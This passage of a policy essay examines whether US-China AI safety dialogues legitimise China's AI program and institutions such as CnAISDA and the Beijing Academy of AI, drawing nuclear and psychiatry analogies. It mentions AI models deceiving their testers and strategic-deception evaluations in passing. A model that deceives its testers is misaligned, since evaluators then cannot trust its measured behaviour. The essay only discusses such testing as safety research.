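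Attendance alone is weak evidence that a program is responsible, because a program with poor safety practices has much the same reasons to attend as one with good ones. A meeting can even make a program look worse. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent mainly diplomats. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Americans complained privately that the talks had not seriously addressed the risks of the most advanced models. They presumably thought less of the Chinese program's competence afterward, or at least of Beijing's interest in the subject.

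### Two nuclear programs and their governments

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. It tested weapons again in 1998, and it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Most suppliers refused to sell India reactors or fuel. The United States accepted the elected Indian government's right to govern and objected only to its nuclear program.

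In a joint statement with Prime Minister Manmohan Singh in July 2005, President George W. Bush called India a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" and said it should have the same benefits as other such states. In return, Singh made commitments that outsiders could largely check. He promised to separate civilian nuclear facilities from military ones, open the civilian ones to international inspectors, continue India's moratorium on nuclear tests, and keep enrichment and reprocessing technology away from countries that lacked it.

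Changing the rules took another three years. The US Congress passed an enabling law in December 2006. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an inspection agreement in August 2008, and a month later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, exempted India from its usual conditions. The United States and India signed a bilateral agreement that October, affirming that its purpose was peaceful cooperation and that it would not affect either country's uninspected nuclear activities. The United States had accepted India's civilian program without judging in the agreement how large India's arsenal should be.

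Foreign acceptance of the program also caused Singh trouble at home. Left-wing parties withdrew their support over the agreement, and his government survived a July 2008 confidence vote by only 275 votes to 256.

The United States objected to both Iran's nuclear program and its government. It had broken off diplomatic relations in 1980, and from 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, the United States and five other powers agreed that Iran could keep enriching uranium within limits that inspectors would monitor. For 15 years, Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, compared with about 90% for a typical weapon, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. For ten years, it could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment.

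The parties also wrote that, if Iran carried out the agreement successfully, its nuclear program would eventually be treated like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons. But the United States did not restore diplomatic relations with Iran. It kept Iran on its list of state sponsors of terrorism and kept its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles. President Barack Obama defended the deal as built on verification rather than trust.

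The Iranian case gives critics of engagement some support, because negotiation turned a prohibited activity into a permitted one. If that counts as legitimizing a program, it can happen even between governments with no diplomatic relations. But the change came from written terms about enrichment, and a seminar on reactor safety would not have produced it. The acceptance was also easy to withdraw. President Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

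An AI workshop sets no terms like those of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which allowed Iran to enrich uranium up to 3.67%. Official talks could come closer if governments agreed, for example, on how capable a model may be at cyberattacks before its developer must restrict access to it. Models below that level would then have a kind of official permission, as Iran's enrichment up to 3.67% did.

### Locks on Soviet warheads

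Governments can also help a rival make its program safer without accepting the program's purpose. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without authorization from arming a weapon. According to RAND, it also shared the technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

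In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to maintain and improve, as each considered necessary, their safeguards against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither had to say that the other's arsenal was the right size or served a proper purpose, and both kept many missiles aimed at each other. An American who learned that Soviet warheads had good locks could worry less about an officer using one without orders and still worry just as much about the Soviet leadership.

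US policymakers decided against sharing the technology for these locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall danger. This objection is about how the recipient would behave, and it would apply even if nobody else ever heard about the locks.

A coded lock does the same job on any country's warhead, because every government wants to prevent launches it has not ordered. Many AI safety techniques are importantly different because they enforce whatever their users consider safe. One of RAND's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This method can teach a model to support either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology, depending on who rates the answers.

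### What "AI safety" covers in Chinese standards

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the usual term for AI safety covers more than the English one. For example, according to China Media Project, standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, require companies to test their models against at least 2,000 questions, update the questions at least once a month, and guard against 31 main risks. A regulator in London would recognize some of these risks, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

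A more detailed set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, tests whether models recognize that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that negative foreign opinion of China can be a national security risk. Companies must meet the regulator's standards before they can legally launch a model in China, so these tests directly affect what users see.

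China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions treat as a threat to national unity. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and instead described the government's efforts to preserve the cultures of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programs, but its answer also promoted the government's initiatives. These answers fit the standard, but the test was very small, with only three chatbots and one question.

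The main risk of confusion comes from words that Chinese and Western developers share. Both use "red-teaming" for deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, to find and fix its weaknesses. Suppose a foreign official hears that a Chinese model passed 1,900 of 2,000 red-teaming questions. If most of the questions were about politics, the 100 failures could include every question about biological weapons. The official would need to see the results for each type of risk before treating the 95% pass rate as good evidence of risk control.

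Joint statements can create the same problem. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on what its English version called "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers were starting to agree about catastrophic risks. China Media Project points out that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the standards on political content. A foreign institute that praises China's commitment to "AI safety" may mean its work on dangerous capabilities, but a Chinese official could quote the praise to support the whole regulatory system, including censorship.

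Participants can reduce this risk by naming the danger they mean, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The U.S. and Chinese governments did not do this in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" and to open a channel for incidents involving it, but that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. An American official might think first of an AI-driven attack on a bank, while a Chinese censor might also think of a chatbot that spreads forbidden political material.

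Disagreement about the term also affects who looks responsible. The Geopolitechs writer, who has taken part in unofficial US-China exchanges, reports that many Chinese experts consider their country's AI regulation fairly comprehensive. Some ask why the United States, which has no general federal AI law, presents itself as the leader on safety. American participants reply that state laws and existing federal rules also apply to AI, and that the most advanced models bring new kinds of risk that no country's existing laws were written to address. The Chinese argument is partly right, because requiring companies to test and register their models is a form of regulation. But a rule that makes a model avoid the topic of Taiwan's democratization doesn't show that its developer can keep the model under control.

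### Evidence of work on catastrophic risk

Some Chinese safety work addresses the dangers that worry Western researchers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, published a framework for managing risks from advanced models. They also published tests of Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception or on whether models could help spread chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute.

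Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said that the laboratory's results were similar to what Anthropic had found. A claim about competence needs this kind of evidence, because Clark works for a competitor and other researchers can compare the methods with their own. Getting it did not require a meeting, since Clark could read the published results and the British institute makes Inspect freely available.

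The evidence is much weaker on what Chinese companies do about the risks such tests reveal. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge of December 2024 but was not among the companies that renewed it in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutes. AI Frontiers considered China's safety research far less mature than America's.

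Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that both countries now take extreme risks seriously. That seems fair for the leading researchers, but it is less certain for the program as a whole, which also includes companies under pressure to release new models quickly.

Safety talks could make the program look more competent than it is, because a foreign delegation that asks to discuss catastrophic risk will mostly meet the people in China who care about it. After three days with researchers from the Shanghai laboratory, a visitor may overestimate how carefully a commercial developer in Hangzhou tests its models. Organizers could correct for this by inviting engineers who decide when models are ready for release and asking them for examples of releases they delayed.

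### Chips and safety

Chinese negotiators have shown more interest in ending restrictions than in hearing praise for their country's safety tests. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* notes that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side of the 2024 dialogue. The delegation objected to US export controls and resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately. Many Chinese experts considered the risks rather distant, while the controls were already harming Chinese companies. They also suspected that the American proposals were meant to keep China in second place.

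Under one proposed compromise, "chips for safety", the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who organizes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, wrote before the May 2026 summit in Beijing that Washington should reject such a deal, as it had in 2024.

Singer gives no detailed argument against exchanging chips for safety measures, but the alternative in the same article suggests one. Singer wants narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks, arguing that managing those risks is in both countries' interest. If so, China has its own reasons to take safety measures, and the United States need not offer chips in return.

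Another difficulty is that the United States would struggle to confirm that China had kept its promises, and it could not easily take back chips after delivery. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Inspectors would probably be refused access to a model's internal workings, and tests from the outside might not detect a violation.

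The exchange would also make Chinese safety measures less informative. A developer that pays for safety tests nobody requires probably cares about the risks. If it would receive thousands of advanced chips for running the same tests, outsiders would learn mainly that it wants the chips. The tests might still prevent accidents, which could be very valuable, but they would be weaker evidence that the developer would remain careful after the deal ended.

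Beijing has continued to link cooperation on AI to US technology restrictions. After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a government dialogue on AI, the *People's Daily* published a commentary that called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation. Tian (2026), in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, reported that the commentary also warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and accused some Americans of trying to "politicise, instrumentalise and weaponise" AI through chip controls, investment restrictions and limits on cloud computing. The commentary implies that a country fit to help govern AI should also be free to buy the hardware for it.

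American policy does not seem to have followed that argument. In March 2025 the US government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations it names, even though Chinese safety researchers regularly met at the academy. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China on terms that gave the US government a share of the revenue. The official AI dialogue had not resumed by then, and safety commitments played no visible part in the decision.

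The controls became stricter again after the talks resumed. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reported a new rule only days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Commerce Department's measures also covered chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers could rent computing power. At the meeting, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised the agreement in an interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them, and said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license.

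### The distillation accusation

A government that wants talks to succeed might avoid criticizing the other side's AI program, making that program look more responsible than it is. The events of 2026 allow a partial test of this worry. The main dispute that year was over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers everywhere use the technique, but American companies restrict customers' use of their models' output to build competing systems.

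US officials raised the subject during the talks, telling Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. Washington also threatened sanctions that month, and Beijing responded by accusing American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026).

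The strongest public criticism came on September 8, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (small units of text) from American systems, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They alleged that the companies used intermediaries to hide their identities and get around geographic restrictions. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, but people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several factors.

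Less than two weeks later, Bessent discussed AI with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent had also joined in the criticism of China on the day of the accusation, telling an audience in Texas that China could never get ahead by distilling American models, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026).

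The US government made a detailed public accusation against the best-known companies in China's AI program while preparing for talks, and the accusation did not stop the talks. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies. In the same response, the ministry recalled that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and said that China was willing to have constructive discussions.

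The desire for good relations may have affected US actions more than US statements. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that a US government committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration had not added them by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. The September advisory recommended that American AI companies detect and obstruct distillation but imposed no penalties on the Chinese companies.

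This restraint is hard to blame on safety talks. The two countries were also negotiating over tariffs and other trade issues, which gave Washington larger reasons to avoid a quarrel, and the committee had approved the listings before the AI dialogue resumed. To show that the dialogue mattered, critics would need evidence that officials delayed a listing to protect the talks, or that they acted more readily when no AI meeting was planned.

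Distillation is also an easy subject for American officials to raise, because it affects American companies' profits and technological lead. They may be less willing to risk a meeting over political censorship in Chinese models, which harms those companies much less. Comparing how often US officials criticized that censorship before and after May 2026 would better test whether talks make a program's purposes look more acceptable.

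## What state-linked institutions gain from being treated as counterparts

A foreign government that wants to talk with China about AI testing has to find a particular body that will answer its invitation, choose delegates and report the results to officials in Beijing. That body is usually a university, institute or laboratory that depends on the state. It may gain more from being chosen as the counterpart than from the discussions themselves.

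### How a foreign choice helps a body at home

Suppose two institutes in a rival state's capital both want to run the country's AI safety work, and the ministry will choose only one. A foreign safety institute invites the first to a joint testing exercise. The first institute can now tell the ministry that it has contacts abroad that its competitor would need a year or two to build. A ministry that wants a voice in international discussions can get one with little effort by backing this institute, which improves the institute's chances of winning a mandate, a budget and more staff. The next foreign government that needs a contact will probably write to the same institute, since somebody else has already checked it, and the institute can show that letter to the ministry too.

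Much of this gain is taken from the competing institute. If the invitation raises the first institute's chance of getting the job from 50 to 70%, the second institute's chance falls to 30%, and the country has one safety institute either way. The rival state gains only if the invitation leads the ministry to create a job it would not otherwise have created, or helps the more capable institute win. Foreigners may still care a great deal about which institute wins, because one that tests whether models could help someone make a pathogen is a more useful partner for them than one that mostly checks chatbots for forbidden political content.

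A foreign invitation probably matters most to an institution while its ministry is undecided and invitations are scarce, and very little to a laboratory that already has a mandate and a large budget.

Choosing a counterpart is a form of recognition, but it does not imply approval of everything the counterpart does. For example, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which the United States attended. Eight months later, the US government put Zhipu on the Entity List, its export blacklist (Federal Register, 2025).

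### A Chinese answer to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest case of an institution developing in response to foreign demand for a counterpart. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents.

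Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, this gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts a model to follow and a reason to act, because there was now an obvious international role for a Chinese institute and nobody filled it. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of creating one. Groups then competed for the role, setting up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June. In a speech at the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide that presented a network with a different name as China's rough equivalent of the foreign institutes.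 Foreign audiences were therefore hearing about possible counterparts before Beijing had publicly endorsed any of them.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten founding members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) concludes that China was left out at least partly because it had no official institute. It also relays other explanations that observers discussed in private. The organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. If the officials did fear this, they valued the institute mainly for the acceptance it would bring abroad.

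CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has eight members:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking
- two research bodies linked to the industry ministry, namely the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
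- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The list omits the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, and a similarly named group in Shanghai. It does include Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation.

The new association described its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with safety institutes elsewhere, and at first it had hardly any other role. Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, or that it would test models, although several of its members already did so separately. Britain, by contrast, had launched its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, who test advanced models themselves. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development"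 in English and after it in Chinese.

Beijing avoided choosing a single institution, so the association's members shared whatever standing the foreign role brought. Tsinghua seems to have gained the most, since the association's address and telephone number are at the university. The China Center for Information Industry Development is an odd beneficiary because it has little to do with AI and provides testing services to the military industry, among other work. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or represent industrial development. Foreign institutes that would never have chosen the center as a partner now meet it when they deal with the association.

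Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA's real effect to come through its members, who gained "political capital" from the launch. As a sign of influence, they point to a Politburo study session in April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the Party leadership had already called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, seven months before the association existed. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. In its first months, the association gained access abroad and perhaps more attention at home, but no power over any Chinese developer.

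### The association in 2026

CnAISDA's foreign contacts have lasted. On July 18, 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it held a closed-door evening meeting on testing and standards with I-AIIG, a governance institute at Tsinghua. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. A new institute with no budget of its own would normally struggle to attract such a group.

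The association now also presents itself as more than a representative, saying it will continue to advance research on evaluating frontier models and promote safety standards. However, the speakers who presented such work in July came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which were doing it anyway. The account mentions no staff, budget or legal authority for CnAISDA itself, and the "positioning and role" of safety institutions was still listed as a topic for discussion.

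Being treated as a counterpart has not made CnAISDA the only channel to China on AI. Two days before the July meeting, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. Governments that want to deal with Beijing on AI can now do so there. The American proposal that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents went through the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier. The Beijing institute that CnAISDA omitted also still has an audience abroad. I-AIIG (2026) reported that Zeng spoke in April alongside the dean of Tsinghua's governance institute at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders.

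So far, this makes CnAISDA little more than a convenient first contact for foreign safety institutes. An official who needs a Chinese company to delay a release would have to contact someone else.

### Laboratories with surveillance ties

Critics have a stronger case where a foreign partnership involves a body that helps the police or the army. *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a December 2025 report by the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks, examines two such bodies, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The Human Rights Foundation sponsored the research. The Shanghai institute is separate from the similarly named Shanghai AI Laboratory, which belongs to CnAISDA and tests models for catastrophic risks.

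Strategy Risks's case studies of the two laboratories described their links to security agencies and identified their overseas co-authors and the grants their papers acknowledged. According to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), the laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, and about 3,000 of them, or 27%, had overseas co-authors. The Shanghai institute's papers acknowledged the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once.

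The security links are serious. Lu Jun, a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, has directed the Shanghai institute since 2020. That company built the policing platform behind mass detentions in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab works with six institutes of the People's Liberation Army. A university that knew this would have good reason to refuse joint work on tracking people in crowds.

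The counts are less informative about harm. A co-authored paper doesn't show who contributed the important idea or whether any police force used it. One of the examples, AlphaTracker, is a tool for studying animal behavior, and the concern is that its methods could also be used to track people. The Foundation says in its release that the collaborations "risk enabling" abuses, but Fox News quoted a version saying they "facilitated" them, which would require evidence of actual use. Fox News also changed "overseas" co-authors to "Western" ones, which could wrongly include researchers from Singapore or Japan. The report calls such collaborations "systemic features" of Chinese AI research, but evidence from two laboratories with known security ties cannot show how common they are.

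The report's main charge about legitimacy is that there has been a "shocking normalization" of treating these laboratories as ordinary research partners. If so, the laboratories have become what Deephouse and colleagues call "accepted", and nobody questions them any more. The report's evidence is that only two of about 30 AI ethics centers publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. This is consistent with the charge, but it is also what one would expect if most ethics centers rarely condemn any particular government. A comparison with the centers' statements about other countries would help to show which explanation is right.

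The laboratories' position at home does not seem to depend on foreign collaborators. Zhejiang Lab received $1.25 billion from its provincial government between 2021 and 2023. The British research program that listed it as a partner had $13 million, which went to the University of Bath. Foreign co-authors may have brought valuable knowledge, but the province had already chosen to support the lab.

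### The Beijing Academy and the export blacklist

None of the collaborations that the Human Rights Foundation singles out was about AI safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a better test of what institutions gain from safety engagement, because it takes part in safety dialogues and the US government accuses it of military work.

In March 2024 the academy helped host the second International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organizers' announcement, lists the academy's founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, and its then chairman, Huang Tiejun, among the participants, along with the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Singapore has also worked with the academy on red-teaming.

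The United States added the academy to the Entity List a year after the Beijing meeting. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule that took effect on March 25, the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses the academy of acquiring and trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernization, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". Since then, exporters have needed a license to send the academy anything that US export rules cover, including some goods made abroad, and officials refuse applications by default. The rule gives no details of the alleged military projects, so outsiders can't judge the accusation from it.

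The academy tried to use its safety work as a defense. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reported the academy's reply the next day, which said that its research was open to the public and that it had actively engaged in international dialogues on AI safety. In Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*, the academy called the listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. This is an example of what critics fear, since an institution under suspicion cited its foreign safety contacts as evidence of its good character.

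The reference did not prevent the academy's listing, and the removal procedure makes it unlikely to help get the academy off the list. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Even if the dialogues impressed a State Department diplomat, a single objection from the Pentagon would keep the academy listed.

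The reference may work better with scientists. The Wire China (2025) argued that the listing would make it harder for countries to cooperate against AI's risks, and anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to keep visiting the academy. The academy's conference in June 2026 included sessions on AI safety, and Andrew Barto, an American Turing Award winner, commented on new research there, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). But the academy would probably attract well-known visitors without any safety program, because its conference also covered many other subjects and it has released about 200 open models.

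### What safety contact adds to ordinary research ties

China and the West have so much scientific contact that a few safety workshops add almost nothing to the total. MERICS (2023), a German institute that studies China, identified nearly 37,000 joint European-Chinese papers relevant to AI from 2017 to 2022, or about 17 a day. In 2024 China was the leading partner in AI research for the United States, Britain and the European Union (Times Higher Education, *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*, 2025).

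Some of these ordinary ties are more troubling than anything on a safety workshop's agenda. The House Select Committee on the CCP found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese collaborators. In September 2026 the British security service MI5 accused the China General Technology Research Institute of acting for China's state security ministry, and warned that over 100 academics in Britain had worked on research the institute paid for. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reported that the research included AI. China called the accusation "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026, *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'*). A laboratory that wants foreign knowledge or famous co-authors can get both from joint work on optics or computer vision, without discussing anyone's safety record.

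Safety contact can give an institution benefits that ordinary scientific collaboration does not. An institution invited to a meeting of national safety institutes is being asked to represent its country, which doesn't happen when it co-writes a paper on optics. Safety contact also introduces the institution to officials, such as the embassy staff who came to CnAISDA's meeting in July. The institution can also cite this contact as evidence of good character. When the Beijing Academy protested against the blacklist, the foreign partnerships it chose to mention were the safety dialogues.

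That claim can mislead people, particularly when the institution has ties to the police. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* objects that technology companies define AI safety in a way that excludes abuse by governments. If Zhejiang Lab joined an international model-testing exercise, it could truthfully call itself a partner in AI safety, whatever happened to its gait recognition research. That label would add something real to what the lab already gains from its thousands of ordinary papers. A foreign institute could limit the problem by publishing what it had and had not examined, or by working with one of the many Chinese groups that have no known police contracts.

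Organizers can also avoid making one institution the national representative, for instance by inviting several and changing the list each year. But an institution without standing at home may be unable to deliver anything. A capable university group is enough for comparing test methods, while getting warnings about dangerous models to the people who can act on them requires a counterpart with influence in Beijing. In that case, strengthening the counterpart's influence serves part of the foreigners' purpose.

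### The Soviet psychiatrists' society

Foreigners can withdraw an institution's standing as well as grant it. From the 1960s, Soviet psychiatrists confined many political dissidents in mental hospitals, often diagnosing them with "sluggish schizophrenia". This supposed illness was so loosely defined that a passion for reforming society could count as a symptom. The All-Union Society of Neuropathologists and Psychiatrists represented these doctors in the World Psychiatric Association, a federation of national societies.

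At its 1977 congress in Honolulu, the association adopted a code of ethics that ruled out compulsory treatment of people who were not ill. The delegates condemned the Soviet abuses by 90 votes to 88 and agreed to set up a committee to review complaints. By early 1983, the American and British societies were among those pressing to suspend or expel the Soviet society at the next congress, in Vienna that summer. The Soviet society resigned before the vote. The congress replied that it would welcome the society back, but expected evidence of improvement first.

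The abuses continued for several years after the society left the association. The large changes came after Mikhail Gorbachev began to relax political controls. The authorities released many of the confined dissidents, and in 1988 they moved the special psychiatric hospitals from the interior ministry to the health ministry. Early in 1989 they allowed a team of American psychiatrists to interview 27 patients and former patients. That October, at the association's congress in Athens, the Soviet delegation admitted that psychiatrists had committed abuses for political reasons. The association readmitted the society on conditions that included a visit by inspectors and possible suspension if the abuses continued.

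Gorbachev's reforms would probably have freed the dissidents held in psychiatric hospitals without the association's pressure, since political prisoners were also leaving the labor camps. That pressure had more effect on the admission of abuse and the inspections, because Soviet officials wanted the society readmitted and the other members could set conditions. At the same congress, the members also accepted the Independent Psychiatric Association, which critics of official Soviet psychiatry had founded that year, so the old society was no longer the only counterpart.

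The World Psychiatric Association had this leverage because membership was formal and the members voted on it. Soviet doctors had broken one of its written rules, and the members could judge the breach because psychiatrists can examine a patient and dispute a diagnosis. The Soviet society also had no other world association of similar prestige to join. AI workshops have invited guests rather than members. Organizers can decline to invite a laboratory, but the laboratory has broken no rule of theirs and can attend another workshop a month later, or China's own conference in Shanghai.

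The closest equivalent in AI is a membership body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China's absence from it in November 2024 seems to have added to the pressure for a Chinese institute, and CnAISDA debuted three months later. But the network had not made any change in conduct a condition of joining, so Beijing could respond by presenting a counterpart without changing how any Chinese company tested its models.

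## What individual scientists gain, and whether they speak for the state

Scientists who attend AI safety meetings have their own reputations, which they keep if they change employers or their institute falls out of favor. A young researcher may gain a lot. An assistant professor in Beijing who signs a statement alongside Geoffrey Hinton can expect more invitations and better co-authors, because foreigners now have a reason to read the professor's papers. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, gains much less from signing the same statement.

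Scientists can also gain influence with officials at home. An official who wants to know what worries engineers in San Francisco may well ask a scientist who met them last month. Foreign friends can offer some protection, since a government that punishes a well-known scientist is likely to face open letters, canceled visits and awkward questions at the next summit. That protection works only if the government cares about avoiding such reactions.

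The same friends can make a scientist look disloyal. In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with hiding links to China. They dropped the case a year later. The case didn't involve AI safety, but it gave Chen's colleagues good reason to be wary of invitations from Beijing. Chinese scientists face similar suspicion at home, where the state security ministry regularly warns the public about foreign spies who pose as academics.

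### What "personal capacity" means

People who attend a meeting in a personal capacity speak for themselves and do not commit their employer or government, but they may not be free to say what they like. An employee of an American AI company would also hesitate to criticize the company's next model in front of competitors.

Chinese participants work under tighter limits. A Party committee leads each public university, and academics generally need approval before they travel abroad for work. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) explains that experts may offer advice within politically permitted boundaries but cannot form independent centers of pressure. Company executives have also learned to be careful. Wang gives the example of the AI company Manus, whose executives were barred from leaving China while the authorities investigated its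 sale to Meta.

Chinese participants don't necessarily just recite instructions. How much a listener can learn from them depends on whether the government has a settled position on the subject. A professor from Beijing who is asked about US chip controls will probably agree with the foreign ministry, and the listener can't tell whether the professor means it. The ministry has no position on how often a particular model deceived its testers, so the professor's answer to that question is more likely to be a personal judgment.

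Some participants go further than their government. Xue Lan, who directs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, both signed a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Beijing has adopted no such halt, and its national plan is for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The signatures are good evidence that the two can differ from official policy and are not mere spokespeople. They don't show that either could oppose the government on something it cares about, because a halt arguably suits whichever country is behind, and Beijing may lose nothing when two professors endorse a nonbinding text.

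### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings of this kind are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao and Yoshua Bengio convened the first with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series.

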